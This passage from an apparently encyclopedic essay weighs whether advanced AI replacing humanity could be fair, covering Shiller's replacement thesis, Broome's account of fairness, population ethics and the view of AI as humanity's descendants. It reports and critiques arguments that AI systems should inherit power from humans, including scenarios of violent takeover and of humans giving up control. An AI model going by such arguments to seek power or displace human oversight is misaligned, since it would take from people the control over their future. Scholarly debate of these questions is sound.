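# Would it be fair for advanced AI to replace humanity?

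## What replacement means and which ideas of fairness apply

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, desirable or even required for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. A few philosophers, computer scientists and technology entrepreneurs hold it. Some think that AI systems could live far better lives than people. Others see these systems as humanity's descendants, or regard a preference for human beings as a prejudice like racism. Critics reply that people may favour their own kind, that people alive today should have a say in what comes after them, and that nobody yet knows whether a machine can feel anything.

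In this debate, replacement means that AI systems take over humanity's place as the main holder of resources and power, whether or not humanity survives. The successor is whatever would take that place. People on both sides also use "replacement" more loosely, for events so different that someone could reasonably welcome one and dread another.

### Four things called replacement

In a violent takeover, AI systems kill or subdue people against their will. Opponents of succession mostly have this in mind. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit on why pro-succession ideas spread, wrote slogans against those ideas, including "ChatGPT 8 Wants Little Timmy's Atoms". People sympathetic to succession tend to reject violent takeover. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on an effective altruism discussion site, holds that a consistent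 utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a human future to an AI one, but it also calls human extinction a terrible outcome for whoever is alive at the time.

Humanity could also be replaced without anyone dying early, if people chose artificial offspring instead of biological children, generation after generation, until no biological humans remained. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives, with little sacrifice by people now living. His argument needs a case of this sort. A reader replying to *Alignment and succession*, a critical essay first published on the blog No Set Gauge, imagines someone in the future who finds a compassionate, poetic "Claude 17" (a much later version of Anthropic's chatbot) and prefers it, as a descendant, to any child he might have. One household can make that choice freely, but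 humanity would end this way only if every household made it or somebody stopped those that refused from having biological children.

A third possibility is that humans stay alive, perhaps in comfort, but lose control without any attack. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions is slower and has higher costs than a rival that does not, and a state that lives off the output of machines has less need of its citizens' work and consent. Each loss makes the next harder to resist. *Alignment and succession* calls approval of this outcome "control successionism" and finds its mildest form reasonable, since AI systems might prove less corruptible than officials. The essay's concern is with the idea that humans should give up choosing and judging altogether, even about their own lives. Many people who worry about AI have this loss of power in mind, but some people would accept it. *Spitting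 in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that we should simply ask a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to arrange the universe as it sees fit, provided that it had godlike intelligence and benevolence.

Lastly, humans might gradually turn into posthumans, beings that come from human activity but are no longer human, whether altered biologically or built as machines. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, usually picture this kind of change and see it as growth. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 essay on wanting to be a posthuman, in which the reader has just turned 170, feels stronger than ever and has invented new forms of art. Some critics see such a change as an ending. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How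 to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the writer Erik Hoel counts a world of gene-edited supermen among the inhuman futures, along with those dominated by machines.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label covers only those who want newly built machines to displace us, and so hides a larger group who want to become the machines themselves. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres grants that one can want posthumans to exist beside ordinary humans (the "coexistence view") without wanting them to supplant us (the "replacement view"), but predicts that coexistence would end in replacement because posthumans would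 find us useless and in the way. In the remarks Torres cites, Altman and Amodei discuss merging and enhancement, and neither calls for ordinary humans to disappear.

*Alignment and succession* makes a further distinction that applies to all these events. It defines "experiential successionism" as the view that a universe in which only AI systems had experiences could be as worthwhile as ours, or better. Someone can hold this view and still want humans to decide, because a generation that freely chose to be the last would have kept control to the end. Someone can also want AI to govern for the sake of humans without holding this view.

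### Good, permissible, required, fair

Whichever event people mean by replacement, they might call it good, permissible, required or fair. It is good if the world would be better with it than without it. It is permissible if those who brought it about, or let it happen, would do no wrong, and required if those who prevented it would do wrong. Whether it is fair depends on how goods are shared among those who have a claim to them.

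These verdicts can differ in ordinary life. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five may bring about the better outcome, but the killing is still impermissible. A woman who keeps both her kidneys acts permissibly, though giving one away would do more good. A teacher who has one cake for thirty children and throws it away treats them all equally but benefits none of them.

Even if a world of AI systems would contain more happiness, it does not automatically follow that anyone must step aside. Some utilitarians can draw that conclusion, because they hold that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Anyone who believes in rights, or in limits on what morality can demand, needs a further argument.

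Descriptions of successionism often combine several judgments in one sentence. Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, defines successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir", a phrase Torres quotes, and that it is wrong to keep the machines down. The first belief is about fairness, because it concerns what AI is due, while the second is about what people are required to do. Kulveit describes ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Calling replacement inevitable is a prediction, and someone can make that prediction without endorsing the outcome. For example, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation between the writer Ruxandra Teslo and an employee of a large AI company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently but added, "It's not my preferred outcome".

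### Broome's account of fairness

People who call resistance to AI unfair need to explain what they mean by fairness. John Broome's paper "Fairness" (1990) offers a suitable account because it distinguishes what is fair from what does the most good.

He starts with someone who has a good to distribute among several candidates. Some reasons for giving it to a particular candidate are claims, meaning that we owe the good to that person. Other reasons, such as benefits to third parties, are not claims. Fairness concerns only claims, and it requires us to satisfy them in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Ben both have claims to twelve loaves and Ann's is twice as strong, Ann should have eight and Ben four. Giving Ann all twelve would override Ben's claim instead of satisfying it in proportion. Because fairness depends only on how well each claim is satisfied relative to the others, giving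 nobody anything can be perfectly fair, as with the cake in the bin.

Now suppose the good is a single dose of medicine, useless if split, and Ann and Ben have equal claims to it. Proportional shares are impossible, so Broome proposes a lottery. A coin toss gives each of them a 50% chance of getting the dose, and that chance is a partial substitute for the dose itself, which he calls a "surrogate satisfaction". The loser still gets nothing, so the outcome is not wholly fair, but it is fairer than having a doctor pick one of them. By the same reasoning, if Ann's claim were twice as strong as Ben's, a weighted draw would give her a two-thirds chance and him a one-third chance.

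Broome illustrates the difference between claims and other reasons with a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One candidate has talents that would make the mission more likely to succeed but wouldn't improve her own chance of surviving. Her talents are a good reason to send her, perhaps a decisive one, but they don't weaken her claim to stay at home, and choosing her because of them is unfair to her. Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

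Much of the argument about AI depends on this point. Suppose a machine could turn a given amount of electricity into far more well-being than a person could. If we want more good overall, that is a reason to give the machine the electricity. Whether we would also owe it the electricity depends on what gives rise to claims, which could be need, desert, a promise or a capacity to benefit. Broome's formula doesn't specify which.

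### Moral status and the value of futures

To have a claim, something must have moral status, which means that its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, for example, whereas smashing a car wrongs the car's owner. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but no agreed test shows whether an AI system is sentient.

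Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. It is speciesist to count a person's pain above a pig's equal pain because the person is human. But the judgement that a person's death is worse because the person had more plans to lose is based on something other than species, so it isn't speciesist, whether or not it is correct.

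Even people who agree about whose interests count may disagree about how to compare futures. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. An invented example with ten living people shows how far the two views diverge. It assumes that the AI systems have moral status and that one scale can measure everyone's lifetime well-being.

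| Future | Ten living people | Those who come after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human children | 6 each | ten humans at 6 each | 120 |
| Artificial offspring, freely chosen | 6 each | ten AI systems at 10 each | 160 |
| Violent takeover | 3 each | ten AI systems at 10 each | 130 |

On the total view, the future with artificial offspring is best, and even the takeover, which halves the wellbeing of the living, is better than the future with human children. On a person-affecting view, the takeover is worse than either alternative, because it is worse for ten people and rescues nobody. Neither of the other two futures is better than the other on such a view, at least if coming into existence is not itself a benefit, because the living do equally well in both and everyone else exists in only one. Someone who holds the total view can still condemn the takeover as impermissible, or point out that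 the peaceful route scores higher. But on the total view alone, the fact that somebody loses has no special importance.

The people who exist in only one future raise what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit gave it its classic form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a community must choose between conserving and depleting certain resources. Depletion would slightly raise the quality of life for about two centuries, then make it much lower for many centuries more. But the policy would also change whom people met and when they conceived their children, and a child conceived from a different egg and sperm is a different person. After a few generations, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation. If those later people have hard lives that are still worth living, depletion has not made them worse off, because they would otherwise never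 have existed. Most people still feel that the community chose badly.

Parfit concluded that the objection to depletion cannot rest on its being worse for anyone. He proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He was writing about people, but if AI systems count among "those who live", the same principle favours the artificial offspring in the table, where ten lives at 10 are compared with ten lives at 6. Defenders of person-affecting views dispute Parfit's argument before it is extended to AI. Some accept that depletion is worse for no one, while others look for a wrong that doesn't depend on a comparison, such as a breach of the duty to leave enough behind.

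If unfairness means denying an individual something they are owed, a being that never exists cannot be treated unfairly. This affects arguments on both sides, since it covers AI systems that nobody builds as well as children who are never born because their would-be parents preferred machines. A living woman who wants grandchildren could still be treated unfairly, and so could an AI system that already existed and could suffer.

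### From *Mind Children* to "successionism"

The modern history of the idea that AI could replace humanity begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and heirs. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces today's technological utopias to Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and finds that in such stories a period of upheaval has to come before paradise.

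In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land offered a much darker version. He argued that capitalism was driving towards an artificial superintelligence and the extinction of the human species, and he did not see this as a reason to slow down. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises an account by Vincent Lê, a philosopher at Monash University, who says Land's aim was to puncture human narcissism. Lê adds that Land's ideas differ sharply from what Silicon Valley now calls accelerationism, so people who favour fast progress today are not necessarily his followers.

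More sober thinkers took up the theme later. The economist Robin Hanson came to describe AI systems as descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a talk in 2023 on preparing for succession. According to *Alignment and succession*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the idea its present name, "successionism". The name came from an opponent of the idea, and the people it describes often prefer other words.

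Elon Musk's brief remarks about humanity's replacement have become more favourable in tone, but they leave his position unclear. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as a call for replacement, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying. Musk's sentence leaves out what would happen to humans, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that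 he still voices concern about AI safety.

### Who holds the view

Most reporting on the view's adherents traces back to one organiser, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. In June 2025 he held a symposium in a $30 million San Francisco mansion on what he calls the "posthuman transition". Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, citing a report in WIRED, gives Faggella's own description of his guests as founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). He also claimed that the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity and have no incentive to discuss it.

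Faggella wants a "Worthy Successor", his term for an AI with qualities that would justify handing it the future. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on that idea, where one speaker, the former US congressman Brad Carson, disagreed and exclaimed that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Guests on Faggella's podcast don't necessarily share his view either. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "successor" for a wiser civilisation that has AI at its disposal, which need not involve the end of humanity.

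Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, is stronger than the article beneath it. The article reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore writes that some of them are "pretty okay with" humanity being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. Accepting an outcome is different from hoping for it, and subjugation is different from extinction.

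Reports that such thinking is common are mostly about giving up power to AI. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there saw control by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. In November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes both the report and Amodei's angry reply that he did not believe in surrendering "human free will" to AI and wanted democratic processes to govern AI. Amodei was denying a stronger claim than Axios had made, and he was speaking for himself, not for his staff.

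Support for replacement in the fuller sense is harder to gauge. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the AI industry, told Qureshi (2026) that she found belief in building a worthy successor there alongside other motives, including genuine optimism for humanity and fear of a "permanent underclass". *Alignment and succession* says that successionists still seem few, but that their influence appears to be growing among the people with the most power over AI. Kulveit, a critic, has the impression that support among philosophers for the forms he discusses is "close to zero", though Shiller's paper does defend a form of replacement.

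None of these accounts is based on a survey of the people who build AI. A figure of 5 to 10 per cent of them circulates, for instance in a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, but the comment gives no source. For the wider public, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents a survey by Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

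## The argument that the future should go to those who would live best

Many parents accept hardship so that their children can have better lives than they had. In his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller extends this attitude to children who are not human. He thinks we should make way for artificial creatures if they could live much better lives than people and if people now living would lose little by it. His argument rests on two assumptions about technology and a moral principle about future generations.

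### What artificial creatures could be like

Shiller first assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish. These minds could be conscious, fall in love, appreciate a mathematical proof and write novels full of self-doubt. Consciousness is the most contested of these abilities, and Shiller addresses it only briefly, in a note. He argues that if networks of neurons control our behaviour, and artificial parts can do what neurons do, then the right arrangement of those parts would behave as we do. He admits that whether it would also feel anything is open to debate. But we credit animals with experiences because they behave somewhat as we do, through similar processes, and he thinks the same kind of evidence would count in favour of machines having experiences.

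Second, he assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out humanity's faults. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, even when those traits made them miserable. Our joints ache and our minds fade as we age. We want things we can't have, and we treat one another cruelly. A designer could aim at well-being directly and produce creatures who were wise, caring, good-humoured and always healthy.

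That assumption concerns what the designers want as well as what the technology can do. A company that sold artificial workers would want them to be diligent and cheap to run, and might not care whether they enjoyed their lives. Shiller's conclusion applies only once we can make creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, so it isn't a reason to give resources to AI systems that may feel nothing.

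### From not harming the future to improving it

The moral part of the argument starts from an idea most people accept, that we should not improve our own well-being if doing so would harm future generations far more than it benefits us. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. It would be wrong, for example, to go on heating the planet for our own economic gain. The principle applies even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller needs that clause because of the non-identity problem: the people who suffer in a hotter world may owe their existence to the policies that heated it.

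His next principle, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, again even if this changes who will exist. Many people would accept the first principle and hesitate over the second. We usually think it worse to break a stranger's leg than to decline to pay for a stranger's operation, and Shiller has to explain why the difference between harming and not helping doesn't matter here.

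Shiller is suspicious of the distinction between doing harm, as polluters do, and merely allowing later lives to be worse than they could have been, as a generation that refuses to make sacrifices does. He thinks its appeal comes from a different distinction, between intending a harm and only foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. People who burn coal rarely intend to hurt their descendants either.

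Or someone might say that we must not lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. The non-identity problem helps answer this objection. Suppose a polluting policy leads to people with lives at 40 units of well-being, and a clean policy leads to different people with lives at 60. The people at 40 would not have existed under the clean policy, so the polluters have not lowered anyone's well-being. If the polluters still acted wrongly, it must be because they chose a future with less well-being over a future with more. But a generation that could bring about lives at 100 and settles for lives at 60 makes the same sort of choice.

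A critic could answer that history has a default course, and that we must not make it worse but have no duty to improve it. Shiller replies in a note that such a course is hard to identify when the future depends so heavily on our choices. That seems to dismiss the idea too quickly, because having human children looks very much like a default. People have always done it and will continue unless something persuades or forces them to stop. Still, being the default doesn't make a practice right, since slavery was once the default in much of the world.

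He has another argument for treating the two principles alike. Most policies with large effects on the future do both good and harm. A dam might power a region for centuries but also flood a valley where people would have lived. If we counted the harm and ignored the benefit, we could never justify building the dam, so benefits to future people must carry some moral weight. This is right, but a benefit might excuse a harm without giving anyone a reason to produce the benefit for its own sake.

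### Choosing the best child

The argument resembles one in medical ethics. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. He called this principle procreative beneficence. Under it, a couple using in vitro fertilisation should choose a healthy embryo over one with a gene for a painful disease. Shiller asks why the choice should be limited to embryos. If an artificial child would have a better life than any biological one, the same reasoning favours the artificial child, and he considers it morally irrelevant that it would be made of silicon. He relies on his own principle instead of Savulescu's mainly because the benefits of replacement would continue through every later generation.

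Savulescu's principle is more modest than this use of it suggests. As formulated in Savulescu and Kahane's *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, it applies to couples who have already decided to have a child and doesn't give anyone a reason to become a parent. Their *Understanding procreative beneficence* adds that it isn't an absolute obligation and compares its force to that of the advice to give your child the best education. They also concede that one of the two best objections to the principle is its commitment to impersonal reasons, meaning reasons to bring about a better outcome even when it is better for nobody in particular. The case for replacement is also committed to such reasons.

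In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that Savulescu treats parents' having some reason to want the best for their children as an obligation to produce the best child possible. Even excellent parents don't do everything that would be best for their children. *First, Do No Harm*, another paper on reproductive choice, combines two alternatives: parents need only have children whose lives will be good enough, and they should consider how a child will affect other people. A healthy human child would normally meet the first condition even if an artificial child could live far better.

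### What the conclusion asks of humanity

Shiller calls his conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race so that the resources go to them.

Shiller's proposal is milder than it sounds. He doesn't defend imposing it on people against their wishes, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end when one generation had artificial children instead of biological ones, or more gradually, as each human generation was smaller than the last. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. People would still be free to have biological children. Shiller claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us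 to do as a species". He leaves open whether it is obligatory, and allows that we might do nothing wrong by refusing.

He also allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. With that concession, and with everyone free to have children, the thesis no longer requires extinction and is mostly a view about who should receive the bulk of the world's resources. He goes further in a note, however, suggesting that it would be about as plausible to end all animal life on Earth too, because wild animals suffer so much.

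Shiller says that readers may take the whole argument as a *reductio*, which shows that an assumption must be false because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. He suggests three ways sceptics might reject the argument. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. He calls this very reasonable, but adds that it leaves the moral question open and that a better understanding of minds might undermine it. They could insist that something about us is irreplaceable, though he finds the obvious candidate, our naturalness, ad hoc. Or they could hold that we owe future generations very little, which he considers extreme.

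### Improving humans, or keeping them for variety

Before reaching this conclusion, Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection makes life richer, since nobody can take pride in overcoming an obstacle they never faced. He accepts that good lives contain obstacles but doubts that evolution happened to give us the ideal number of them. We don't think we're lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they'll appreciate being solvent later. If some imperfections improve a life, designers could include those and leave out the rest.

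Shiller expects that perfecting human beings would be harder than replacing them with artificial creatures, because our traits arise from complicated interactions between genes and environment, and removing one fault may create another. Even perfected humans would need food and space. People already use much of the Earth's surface for agriculture, and he thinks artificial creatures might support themselves on far less. This part of his argument depends on engineering facts that nobody yet knows.

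The last objection compares us to gorillas and giant pandas, which we preserve although their lives may be less valuable than ours. Shiller responds that artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than people do, and that humans have been terrible for natural diversity. He adds that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to increase variety. This remark fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. If we created a human for the sake of variety and she had a good life, it is unclear what she could complain about, since she would otherwise never have existed.

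### Adding up the gains

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on how one counts. Suppose each generation has 1,000 members, and a human life contains 50 units of well-being while an artificial life contains 100. If humanity makes way for AI, each member of the last human generation loses 5 units, and each member of the next 100 generations has 50 units more than a human would have had.

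| | Last human generation | The next 100 generations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 50,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,050,000 |
| Replacement | 45,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,045,000 |

On the total view, replacement is better by almost five million units, and the gains are a thousand times as large as the losses. On a person-affecting view, only the 5,000 units lost by the last humans count. Nobody gains the extra 50 units, because no artificial creature would otherwise have been a human with a life worth 50. The person-affecting verdict changes only if coming into existence is itself a benefit, in which case the artificial creatures benefit more than the human children would have.

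Consciousness matters so much to the total view because, if the artificial creatures felt nothing, their lives would contain no well-being and the next 100 generations would be worth zero. With the same figures as before, replacement has the higher expected sum only if the chance that the creatures are conscious is at least slightly above 50%. If they are as efficient as Shiller hopes, and the resources for one human could support ten of them, the chance needs to be only about 5%. Someone who would refuse to stake humanity's future on a 5% chance has a reason to doubt this way of adding up well-being, whatever they think of machines.

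A further problem is that the total view would give the future to whichever beings needed the fewest resources to be slightly content, rather than to those who would live best. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future that humans and AI systems share, connects what it calls "the temptation of replacement" with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the implication of the total view that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. In the example, replacing one artificial creature at 100 units with a million simple minds at 0.001 units each would raise the sum to 1,000. Shiller avoids this result by requiring significantly better lives and by not committing himself to the total view, but he then needs another explanation of why we should create more well-being.

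*Eigenism* proposes that we judge the future from within the existing society instead of comparing possible worlds from outside. This approach blocks wholesale replacement, but it also gives individuals the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to the group. That is uncomfortable, because most of us think a lonely man's pain matters as much as anyone else's, even if he contributes nothing that others couldn't.

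### Whether anyone has a claim to be created

Many people believe that we should not have a child who would live in unrelieved agony, but that we have no duty to have a child merely because it would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson first discussed it in 1967. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) defends it at length and quotes John Broome, who spent almost fifteen years arguing against the asymmetry and still finds it intuitive. Broome notes that when a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined well-being may be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts those descendants when deciding whether a crash barrier is worth the money.

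If the asymmetry is correct, the ten million units in the table give us no reason to create the artificial creatures. The asymmetry would also provide part of the dividing line that Shiller could not find, since we could have a duty to prevent future misery without a duty to produce future happiness.

The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that morality is about avoiding complaints. A child in agony could complain that we created her, but a happy child whom we never have cannot complain, because she never exists. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, quotes Abelard Podgorski's phrase "no ghostly complaints" for this idea.

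Beings who never exist have no claims in Broome's sense either, so leaving an AI system unbuilt is unfair to nobody. Shiller finds something selfish in the fear that AI will endanger our species. Even if he is right, selfishness towards beings who never exist would be ungenerous rather than unfair.

Supporters of replacement can answer that we may have a reason to create someone without owing it to them. They can also argue that if we decide against having a miserable child, she never exists either, so if her possible suffering counts, a happy child's possible joy should count too. People who hold the asymmetry reply that creating the miserable child produces a real victim, whereas if we decline to create the happy one, no victim ever exists.

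### When somebody will exist either way

The complaint theory has a well-known gap. If you could create either a person who has thirty happy years or a different person who has seventy, most people think you should create the second. But if you created the first, she would have no complaint, since her life is good and she could not have had the longer one. The asymmetry alone also does not imply that a polluting policy is wrong if it leaves later people with lives that are poor but worth living. Anyone who wants to keep the asymmetry and still condemn that policy needs a further reason for preferring better lives, and that reason might also favour artificial creatures.

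Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to supply one by comparing procreation with promising. A promise gives you a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises simply so that you can keep them. Similarly, he argues, our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, judge his account more plausible than earlier ones but have reservations. *Against conditional beneficence*, an essay on an effective altruism discussion site, objects that Frick conflates the idea that a reason concerns a particular individual with the idea that it depends on that individual's existing. One could accept the first and still think it worth creating someone for the sake of the life they would have.

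Pummer writes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create that life, whereas its happiness can only make creating it permissible. But he also argues that we can have a duty to ensure that future people live better lives rather than worse ones. So on his view, it would not automatically be permissible to choose human successors when much happier artificial ones were available.

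Aaron's theory seems at first to offer a better defense of humanity. It says we have reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. Aaron counts unfulfilled potential as bad, and he measures a being's potential by how well members of its kind can live. If we could create either a person who would die at thirty or one who would die at seventy, we should create the second, because the first would miss far more of what a human life can offer. A thousand people who lived like crabs, with only an occasional mild pleasure, would suffer a great misfortune that a thousand crabs would not. But a thriving cat has no unfulfilled potential, so he concludes that we have no moral reason to create a thriving human instead of a thriving cat. By analogy, we would have no reason to create a thriving machine instead of a thriving human, however much better the machine's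 life was.

The analogy depends on where we draw the boundaries between kinds. A good human life leaves little potential unfulfilled if machines and humans are as different as cats and humans. But if both belong to one kind, such as intelligent beings, even the happiest human falls far short of what a member of that kind could achieve. Aaron notes that his approach works well for known, actual kinds and that merely possible kinds may need different treatment.

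Using the asymmetry to argue against replacement faces a more serious difficulty. To handle choices between different lives, Aaron proposes that creating a life is unjustified, other things being equal, if an alternative life would contain at least as much good and less bad. Shiller's creatures would have such lives, because they are assumed to have all the joys of a human life without the arthritis, the cruelty and the early death. If a couple could have such a child, this principle implies that having a human child would be unjustified, although having no child would be fine. Even though the asymmetry removes the reason to create happiness, it leaves the reason to avoid suffering, and human lives contain a good deal of suffering.

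Aaron sets aside effects on other people, so a couple's own wish for a human child could still change this result. The argument also works only if designers can keep suffering out of artificial lives. If some of the creatures turned out miserable, the asymmetry would count heavily against making them, and no amount of happiness in the others would give us a reason to take the risk.

Frick mentions a version of the asymmetry on which we should be neutral only about creating lives within a certain range of well-being, and have a reason to create any life above it. Ordinary human lives might fall within that range and artificial lives above it. Frick concentrates on the simpler version, which treats all happy lives alike, but someone who found the restricted one more plausible could reject a duty to have children and still accept a reason to build very happy machines.

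### Two cases against building them

Other philosophers have considered similar questions and concluded that we should not create such beings. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, asks why anyone would build a machine with the moral status of a person. We couldn't use it as a servant, because a person is not a tool. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that we could design artificial people to enjoy serving us, but Balistreri replies that this would deny them the chance to choose their own lives, and that they would still be slaves even if they were happy.

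We might want the machine as our child. It would resist disease, and its parents could restore it from a saved memory after an accident. But it might be cleverer than its parents and able to look after itself from its first day, so that it never formed the bond that grows out of a baby's dependence. Balistreri suggests letting such machines grow up slowly, by moving their memories into increasingly adult devices.

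He recognizes that procreative beneficence, applied to these machines, would tell parents to have no more human children. He rejects the principle because it asks too much of parents, whose happiness also matters and whose frustration would harm the child. He also claims that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but that objection fits the total view better than it fits procreative beneficence, which concerns which child to have once you have decided to have one. He replaces it with a principle of parental responsibility: parents should try to ensure that their child has a good life, but it needn't be the best possible, so a human child can meet the standard.

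But Balistreri worries that it might not always do so. If machines took the best jobs and made the important decisions, people could end up at the margins of society, and a human child might no longer have a good life. Parents would then have a reason to prefer an artificial child even under his more modest principle. He thus concedes that replacement could become the responsible choice once artificial persons dominate society. He also fears that machines with their own morality might decide that the world would be better without us. He concludes that if we can't shape their values through education, we should prevent machines from becoming persons.

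*Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (Conklin 2023) considers AI systems whose interests exceed ours in quality or quantity. They might feel more intense pleasure than we can, experience more of it in an hour because their minds run faster, or exist in enormous numbers because we can copy them. Conklin thinks a Kantian, who values rational choice, would probably see no duty to create them, whereas a utilitarian would see at least a provisional one.

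Conklin argues that other considerations override a duty to create ever more AI systems. The argument is modelled on an environmental form of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Some philosophers argue that people should have fewer children, perhaps only for a time, because climate change threatens humanity's survival. Conklin argues that AI systems would create a similar threat to themselves. Their hardware wears out quickly and needs rare metals that are hard to extract, and we recycle badly. Powering it would worsen climate change, while floods and fires could destroy the power grids the systems depended on. Following such a duty would therefore lead to their destruction and perhaps to ours.

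This objection applies to building such systems with today's industry, and cleaner energy or better recycling would weaken it. Conklin answers that even a stable population would eventually use up the metals. But on the total view, a population that lasted for a thousand happy years would still have been worth creating. Conklin's argument does challenge Shiller's assumption that artificial creatures would need far less from the planet than we do. Conklin thinks that a smaller human population could live on renewable resources but that AI systems could not. Neither paper estimates how much metal or energy a conscious machine would need, so it is unclear which population the Earth could support for longer.

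## The argument that AIs are our descendants

Shiller thinks we should make way for artificial creatures because they could live better than we do. Another argument for succession, which doesn't depend on how well they would live, is that AI systems are our descendants. On this view, it is unfair to demand control over them that our ancestors never had over us, since every human generation has handed the world to successors whose values it would have disliked.

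Hans Moravec, Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton have done the most to develop this argument. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. Each states part of the argument, but readers have to piece together its conclusion about fairness from their remarks.

| Step | Who holds it |
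|---|---|
| Values change so much over time that people would dislike those of their distant successors | Hanson |
| No generation has had much control over that change | Sutton |
| AI systems are our descendants in the sense that matters | Moravec and Hanson; Sutton says we can choose whether to see them that way |
| We should let the values of AI systems change about as much as human values would have changed | Hanson |
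| It is unfair to demand more control over AI systems than our ancestors had over us | None of the three in so many words; Sutton's warning against "entitlement" comes closest |

### What makes something a descendant

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the argument its family metaphor. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to his hopes, opens with a passage in which he foresees the human race "swept away by a tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec doesn't regard this as oblivion. In his view, a person is a pattern of activity in a head and body, the material that carries the pattern is only "jelly", and you would survive as a machine that ran your pattern. His mind children would therefore include former humans as well as machines that people had built.

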